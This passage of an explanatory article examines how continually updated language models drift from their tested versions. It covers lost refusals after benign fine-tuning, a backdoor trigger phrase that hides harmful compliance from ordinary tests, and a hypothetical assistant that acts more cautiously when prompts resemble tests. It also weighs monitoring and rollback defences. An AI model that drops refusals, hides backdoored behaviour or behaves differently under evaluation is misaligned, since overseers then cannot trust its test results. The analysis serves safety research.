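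*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) analyses a similar choice for writing style. In its model, each writer has a fixed preferred style and mixes it with the AI's. To illustrate the paper's formulas, suppose 80% of writers prefer to use a phrase 90% of the time, and the other 20% prefer to use it 10% of the time. Also suppose that everyone gives equal weight to their own preference and the AI's style.

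| AI model | Majority's use of the phrase | Minority's use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% |
| Shared, fixed at 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Shared, updated on everyone's writing | 82% | 42% |
| Personal, with two thirds of its feedback from its own user | 86% | 26% |
| Personal, with all its feedback from its own user | 90% | 10% |

Updating the shared model pulls both groups towards the majority's habit, but the gap between them stays at 40 points, the same as with the fixed model. In simulations with 100 authors, diversity was about three times higher when personal models learned only from their own users than when they all learned from the whole population.

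Personal models look much safer here than in the toy model because authors have a fixed preference to return to. In the toy model, the AI's slant adds to the user's own. Thejaswi and colleagues used no human data, so their results can't show which assumption is more realistic.

In an intermediate case, competing models may each learn from a different audience. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, draw on an experiment with 1,884 Americans in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude. To test the possible effects of such sorting, they trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback, one from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican audience.

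On survey questions that divide the parties and were not used in training, the two copies disagreed 41% of the time for a small Qwen model, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. Some of these differences may be random, but on average they matched the politics of the feedback in all five runs for each model. Qwen also showed the effect on subjects left out of its training, and the other two showed it less consistently.

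Pooling the feedback almost removed the difference. Copies of a smaller Qwen model disagreed on 31.9% of questions when their feedback came from separate audiences, 16.9% when half of it came from the general population, and 3.8% when all of it did. These figures come from one run per condition.

Törnberg and colleagues then simulated 5,000 users choosing among four models that learned from their own audiences. Small initial differences between the models could grow as users moved to the model closest to their views. These differences mostly stopped growing when the researchers randomly reassigned the feedback between models. But they haven't tested whether real users would notice the differences produced by training and switch models because of them, so this study doesn't show the full loop either.

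A shared model can also give different users different answers. When the researchers trained Mistral on balanced feedback labelled with each user's party, it answered about 19–24% of questions differently for Democrats and Republicans. Pooling everyone's feedback therefore may not prevent private loops if the model can distinguish between users.

Studies of real people have mainly used shared models, as in the research on wording and WildChat. The evidence on models that update separately for each person comes from simulations. In the hindsight-learning and OpenClaw-RL experiments, the researchers chose the simulated users' preferences, so the model could adapt to those preferences but not change them.

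## Drift from the tested model, and the limits placed on it

Repeated updates move a model away from the version its developer tested, even when the reward is accurate and users never change. The unintended part of this change is called drift. For example, training on coding conversations also affects how the model answers medical questions and whether it refuses dangerous requests.

### Why an update spreads

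Suppose a small gradient step makes reply y to prompt x more likely. Its effect on another reply, y′, to another prompt, x′, is approximately

change in log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η × [ ∇log π(y | x) · ∇log π(y′ | x′) ]

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The sum is positive if both replies would push the weights in broadly the same direction, and negative if they would push them in broadly opposite directions. Because a network uses the same weights for everything, the sum is rarely exactly zero.

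In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on science questions with SDPO, the self-distillation method used for learning in hindsight. Its score on that kind of question rose from 50.5% to 72.3%, but its score on GPQA, another set of hard science questions, fell from 62.9% to 57.4%. Its coding and logic scores rose. Across their experiments, the biggest losses came on tasks moderately different from the training data, which were close enough for the updates to affect them but too different to benefit.

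Refusals are at risk because a model's tendency to answer is partly shared across all requests. As a toy example, let the log-odds that a model answers a request be a + c, where a depends on the request and c is a general tendency to answer. Suppose a is 3 for an ordinary request and −5 for a dangerous one. Training on ordinary requests favours answering, so it can raise c, which also raises the log-odds of answering the dangerous request.

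| General tendency to answer (c) | Ordinary requests answered | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 50% |

A developer who looked only at ordinary requests would see a small improvement. A real network can also learn to treat the two kinds of request differently, so researchers have to measure how much c moves by experiment.

### Harmless training and lost refusals

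Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known early evidence in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained two chat models for one pass on Alpaca, a standard set of everyday instructions and answers, then sent them 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 graded the replies, and the share given the worst possible grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage.

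*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats this kind of test on newer models. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training either all its weights or a LoRA adapter on Alpaca examples.

| Training | Unsafe replies to harmful requests | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
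| 100 examples, adapter | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 examples, adapter | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The jump to 75.4% took only about 25 gradient steps, but the settings were harsh. After 5,000 examples, the fully trained model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, so the training had damaged much more than its refusals. The last row is more worrying for a developer, because the model lost only three points of general knowledge while unsafe replies rose from 6% to 45%. The size of the effect varies a lot between models, since the same adapter training raised unsafe replies from Qwen2.5-7B only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

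To explain why refusals break so easily, Guo and colleagues measured how much the log-probability of a refusal changes when the weights change slightly. After training on 100 examples, this sensitivity had grown 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for correct answers to science questions. They conclude that the model still detects harmful requests, but that training disrupts a late step that turns this detection into a refusal.

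The sensitivity measurement is weaker evidence than it looks. The gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the probability approaches 1, so sensitivity would tend to rise in any model that had stopped refusing, whatever the cause. Other results fit their account better. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that training suppressed audio models' refusals but left their ability to detect harm intact. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites work suggesting that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

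Restoring refusals also took little data. Ten safety examples were enough to reduce unsafe replies to zero after training on 100 harmless ones, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Guo and colleagues also tested the repaired models on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, but these don't measure whether the models began refusing harmless requests.

### Training on the model's own samples

Some training methods cause less forgetting than others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) did dozens of training runs with different settings on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, using maths, science questions and tool use. In some runs the model imitated answers written elsewhere, and in others it learned by reinforcement learning from its own samples, called on-policy training. At similar scores on the new task, the on-policy runs kept their scores on six older benchmarks almost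 unchanged, while the imitation runs' scores fell.

The proposed explanation is that on-policy training finds a solution close to the original model. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 90% of its samples, using various wordings. Keeping only the correct replies preserves the relative frequencies of their wordings, and the KL divergence from the original model is −log 0.9, or 0.11. This is the smallest divergence possible for a policy that always answers correctly. If the model instead learns to always use a teacher's wording, to which it had given a probability of 1%, the divergence is −log 0.01, or 4.6, although the answer is no more correct.

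In a small image network trained to tell odd digits from even ones, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, KL divergence from the original model on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In language models, it accounted for 71%. Imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the training labels were chosen to minimise this divergence. The distance from the original model therefore seems to matter more than the training method.

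In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same advantage in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Training on correct replies collected once from the initial model still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but collecting new samples before each pass through the data greatly reduced the forgetting. A developer who trains for weeks on old logs would therefore lose much of the benefit.

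Several results limit how far this finding extends:

- Imitation can work well when the teacher resembles the student. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model that imitated a larger Qwen model beat the reinforcement-learning models on GPQA-Diamond, while a Gemma model trained on the same teacher's answers forgot much more widely.
- The size of the updates may matter too. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) attributes the difference to imitation making larger weight changes, and suggests that the result could reverse if reinforcement learning made the larger ones. In the digit test, however, weight changes predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did.
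- Using the model's own samples doesn't make every training target safe.

The clearest evidence for the last point comes from self-distillation. Hübotter and colleagues reported that SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO on a coding task. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) used a related method, with demonstrations in the teacher's prompt, and reported that one model could learn several skills in sequence without getting worse.

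Wang, Zhao and colleagues got a different result when they trained a model on maths, science, tool use and coding in turn. SDPO with a frozen teacher first raised the maths score from 32.7% to 56.4%, but by the end of the sequence it had fallen to 34.4%. Tool use ended at 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. GRPO produced smaller gains at each stage but left the model better than the original in every category. Hübotter and colleagues measured forgetting after only one task, so their result doesn't rule out damage that builds up over several. The good result with demonstrations did come from training on a sequence of tasks, but demonstrations may be more reliable than the feedback in SDPO's prompt.

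Low forgetting also doesn't help if the reward favours bad behaviour. If users approve when the model drops a refusal, on-policy training will teach the model to drop refusals while preserving its other skills.

### What an average hides

If KL divergence predicts forgetting, a developer could monitor it and stop training when it gets too large. But the average divergence over all traffic can stay small while rare behaviour changes completely.

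Suppose 0.1% of prompts are dangerous requests. The model used to answer 0.7% of them and now answers them all, while its replies to everything else stay the same. The divergence on dangerous requests is −log 0.0067, or 5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The average is

mean KL = 0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.005

A limit of 0.05 on the mean divergence would allow the same reversal on 1% of all traffic. The developer would need to measure divergence separately on a set of dangerous requests, and probably on each kind of danger, because Qi and colleagues found that refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others.

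Average test scores have the same problem. None of the six older benchmarks in *RL's Razor* tests refusals. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests, but their main measure of forgetting is an average over five tests, so a 20-point loss on one test would lower the average by only four points.

### How safety evaluations go out of date

A safety evaluation describes the weights that the evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued in January 2026 that such an evaluation becomes less valid as a model keeps learning, with something like a half-life. If a model were updated every five hours, Cursor's reported schedule, a week-long evaluation would end more than 30 releases after the version it tested.

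In its most concrete scenario, a coding assistant refuses a request, and the user objects that they are a security professional who needs the code for a penetration test. Most people who say this are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it gradually learns to give in when people object. Any malicious users would also be pleased to get an answer, so the signal doesn't distinguish them from honest users.

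This is an argument about a hypothetical assistant rather than a measurement, but some evidence makes it plausible. Liu and colleagues found users praising models for not refusing inappropriate requests. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that training a model to answer harmless requests it once refused can weaken its refusal of harmful ones, though ordinary harmless data did only modest damage in their setting. Neither result shows how quickly refusals would erode in a real product, or whether the developer's other safety training would be enough to offset this.

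The Oxford analysis also describes an assistant that becomes better at exploiting vulnerabilities because security researchers discuss them with it, and another that learns to behave more cautiously when a prompt resembles a test. Even a recent evaluation of the second assistant would overstate how cautiously it behaves in ordinary use.

Running evaluations more often is expensive. Chan warns in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that models may also overfit to tests they are given repeatedly, especially if the results feed into training. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping test conversations out of the training data, but can't exclude every user message that resembles them.

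Chan considers forgetting less of a problem than it used to be, because large models have more capacity and developers can use adapters and replay old data. The experiments on refusals suggest that developers shouldn't assume the same of safety training without testing it separately.

### A fixed reference or a moving one

A KL penalty towards the tested model limits the total change. If the reference instead moves with each update, rewards for the same behaviour compound, and their effect after k rounds is exp(k × reward / β) rather than exp(reward / β). Suppose the tested model answers 0.7% of dangerous requests, and users' reactions reward answering slightly more than refusing, with reward / β = 0.5.

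| Rounds | Dangerous requests answered, fixed reference | Moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 50% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 99.3% |

If the reward changes direction between rounds, the exponents partly cancel. A steady preference among users keeps adding up.

The closest experimental evidence comes from self-distillation, where the teacher supplies a target instead of a penalty. Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared a frozen teacher with one that moved 5% of the way towards the student at every step. After maths training, the student averaged 71.9% on five benchmarks with the frozen teacher and 65.3% with the moving one. When trained on four tasks in sequence, the student with the moving teacher collapsed after the third.

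A frozen teacher becomes less useful as the student improves, so the paper also tests replacing the teacher with a copy of the current student every ten steps and keeping it fixed in between. This raised the average to 72.9%. The result suggests that occasional abrupt changes to a reference can be less harmful than constant small ones, but it doesn't show how to stay close to the tested model, because each replacement moves the teacher further from it.

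A fixed reference also blocks useful learning. If the correct answer to a question has changed, and the tested model gives the new answer a probability of 0.1%, a reward of 1 with β = 0.25 can raise this to only about 5%, no matter how many rounds follow. One compromise is to move the reference only after a full safety evaluation. This limits the drift between evaluations, but small changes that each pass an evaluation can still add up.

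A KL penalty also does not reliably prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with a penalty (β = 0.05) and without one, and found a similar balance of learning and forgetting in most cases. A penalty computed on live traffic also gives little weight to rare prompts, so it does little to stop training on ordinary requests from changing how the model responds to rare ones. Qi and colleagues suggest that licences for open models could require a KL penalty computed on a set of dangerous prompts, which would address this weakness. However, the penalty would still preserve any faults that the tested model already had.

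### Replaying old data

Replay mixes older training examples with new ones, so that each update also trains the model to keep its earlier behaviour. To preserve refusals, the mix includes harmful requests paired with refusals.

Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples into the data when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca. Without safety examples, 31.8% of replies to harmful instructions got the worst grade. The rate was 21.8% with 250 examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000, all far above the original model's 5.5%. Guo and colleagues had much more success by training on safety examples afterwards, but they used different models and settings, so the timing may not explain the difference. The next round of ordinary updates could also undo such a repair.

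The 2026 essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes repeating the repair by giving the model a little character training, meaning training in its intended values and manner, before releasing each day's version. This is reasonable given the evidence that small repairs work, but Guo and colleagues didn't test many alternating rounds of damage and repair. Williams and colleagues' experiments also give reason for caution, because safety data barely reduced manipulation that users kept rewarding.

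Replay can also mean reusing recent data to learn more from it. *CLaaS* (continual learning as a service; Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that stores conversations from use and trains an adapter on them while the model keeps answering. An opposing model tried to make Qwen3-8B break the rules in its instructions, changing its tactics as Qwen3-8B improved. A verifier scored whether Qwen3-8B followed the rules. The 100 scenarios came in five blocks of 20.

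| Method | Final success | Points lost on earlier blocks | Success on blocks not yet seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27.2% | – | – |
| Earlier examples in the prompt | 24.1% | 8.9 | 28.3% |
| REINFORCE++ | 43.9% | 8.3 | 37.0% |
| PPO | 49.0% | 5.4 | 37.6% |
| SDPO | 75.2% | 4.2 | 61.2% |

REINFORCE++ and PPO are policy gradient methods that learn from scores, while SDPO learns from feedback in words.

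With REINFORCE++, success improved as the age limit on reused conversations rose from 1 update to 25, but training became unstable at 50 because the stored replies came from a policy too different from the current one. SDPO remained stable at a limit of 50.

These results are good evidence that replay can speed up learning from scarce data, but weaker evidence that it prevents forgetting. Fallah and colleagues report how the age limit affected average success, but not how it affected losses on earlier blocks. All the blocks also used the same type of task, which may be why SDPO retained so much more here than in the four-task sequence. The scoring was far more consistent than users' reactions would be, and the experiment covered only one model.

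Replay uses compute that could go towards new data, and it requires the developer to keep old conversations, including private ones. It protects only behaviour that the stored examples cover. If old replies contain flattery or a false claim, replay will preserve those too.

### Removable adapters and resets

Removing an adapter restores the tested model exactly. An adapter also restricts how the weights can change, which in Guo and colleagues' tests nearly eliminated the early loss of refusals but not the later loss. *RefusalGuard* (2026) similarly found that training an adapter on school maths problems weakened safety substantially, though less than training on harmful data did.

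The comparison with full training is not entirely fair, because Guo and colleagues used different learning rates and batch sizes for the two methods and did not match them for how much each had learned. Fallah and colleagues cite a 2024 paper whose title, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, describes the likely trade-off. Keeping the original weights also provides no protection while an adapter is active, because the adapter can override the refusals those weights produced. If the developer merges the adapter into the base model, it is no longer simple to remove.

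A reset removes accumulated updates on a schedule, whether or not there are signs of trouble. In the moving-reference example, returning to the tested model after every five rounds would keep the share of dangerous requests answered at or below 7.6%. There is some evidence from test-time adaptation that resets can also improve performance. Rannen-Triki and colleagues' model predicted text better when they reset its weights before each book. But the books were mostly unrelated, so there was little to gain from remembering the last one. If an assistant is supposed to learn a team's habits over months, resets would erase what it had learned.

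A gentler version pulls the weights back a little at every step, as in dynamic evaluation. Let d be the distance from the tested weights in some direction, g a constant push from the training signal, and λ the strength of the pull:

next d = (1 − λ) × d + g

The distance levels off at g/λ, so with λ = 0.01, drift can never exceed the equivalent of 100 unopposed steps. However, a lesson that appears only once fades by half in about 69 steps. The pull weakens useful corrections and unwanted changes alike, so strengthening it to limit drift always makes the model lose useful corrections sooner.

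Resetting the weights doesn't change the saved conversations or the users. If the developer retrains on those conversations, the drift may return.

### Filters and outside checks

A filter is meant to remove dangerous examples before they affect the weights. It can help against deliberate attacks, but harmless data contains nothing obvious to remove. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples least likely to conflict with safety training. After training on these examples, three versions of Llama still showed a rise in the share of unsafe replies, to between 53% and 71%. That share was lower than with randomly selected examples in five of the six comparisons and higher in the sixth.

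Moderation filters can miss even clearly harmful data. In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran 100 explicitly harmful instructions through three moderation tools, which flagged 17%, 4% and 6% of them. GPT-4 flagged all of them, so better filters are possible. Filtering is harder with live updates because an attacker can spread examples over time so that no single batch looks suspicious, as *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out. A strict filter would also discard legitimate conversations about security or medicine, so the model would learn least in subjects where mistakes can be serious.

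Outside checks monitor the model without changing how it learns. Chan suggests using classifiers to monitor requests and replies during use. A classifier won't drift along with the model if the developer keeps the classifier's weights fixed and doesn't train the model on its verdicts. She also suggests probes, which read the model's internal activity and need less compute. Probes could become inaccurate as the model changes, but the evidence that models still detect harm after they stop refusing gives some hope that a probe would keep working.

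False alarms limit how strict such a check can be. If 0.1% of requests are dangerous, a classifier that catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce about ten false alarms for every correct one. Such a classifier also misses any failure it wasn't trained to recognise, such as flattery or a gradual loss of skill at maths.

Chan also suggests testing for consistency where no fixed answer exists. For example, traffic rules may change over the years, but a self-driving car should follow them the same way day and night. A developer could check whether an assistant gives the same medical advice when a user mentions a political opinion. A model that is wrong in the same way every time would still pass. Chan says that researchers have not yet applied either classifiers or consistency tests to continual learning, and that these methods probably won't be enough.

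### Release tests and rollback

Before each release, a developer can run the new version on a fixed set of questions and block it if the results get worse. Using the same questions makes versions comparable, but small changes are hard to detect. With 330 harmful requests and an unsafe rate of 5.5%, random variation gives a margin of about 2.5 percentage points either way. If every release raises the unsafe rate by 0.2 points, comparing each version with the previous one is unlikely to reveal the increase. After a week of releases every five hours, the total increase would be about 6.6 points, which a comparison with the originally tested model would probably catch.

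The test also becomes weaker if the developer keeps making small changes to the model and retesting it. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40%. Keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly helps, but makes comparisons over time less exact.

A fixed set of test questions can also miss a hidden fault. Qi and colleagues trained a model to comply with harmful instructions only when they contained a secret phrase. On the ordinary test, 4.2% of its replies got the worst grade, compared with 63.3% when the phrase was added. This was a deliberate attack, and accidental drift is unlikely to be so well hidden. But it shows, as the GPT-4o update did, that a good score covers only the kinds of prompt in the test.

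Thorough testing also slows learning. While a version waits for approval, the conversations collected from the previous one become less representative of the model in training, which weakens the advantage of on-policy data. A developer could run a short test on every version and a full one each week, but some drift will reach users between full tests.

If a fault does reach users, the developer can roll back to an earlier version. This works whatever caused the fault, as long as the developer notices it and has kept the old weights. For GPT-4o, the previous version was the obvious choice because a single update had caused the problem. With gradual drift, there is no obvious version to return to. Going back one day may remove little of the drift, while going back three months also discards everything useful the model has learned since.

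The Oxford analysis proposes detailed logs of what a model learned and when, which would help a developer find that point. The developer could also use the logs to identify conversations with the faulty versions and leave them out of later training. Otherwise, the restored model could relearn the same behaviour from the faulty versions' replies.
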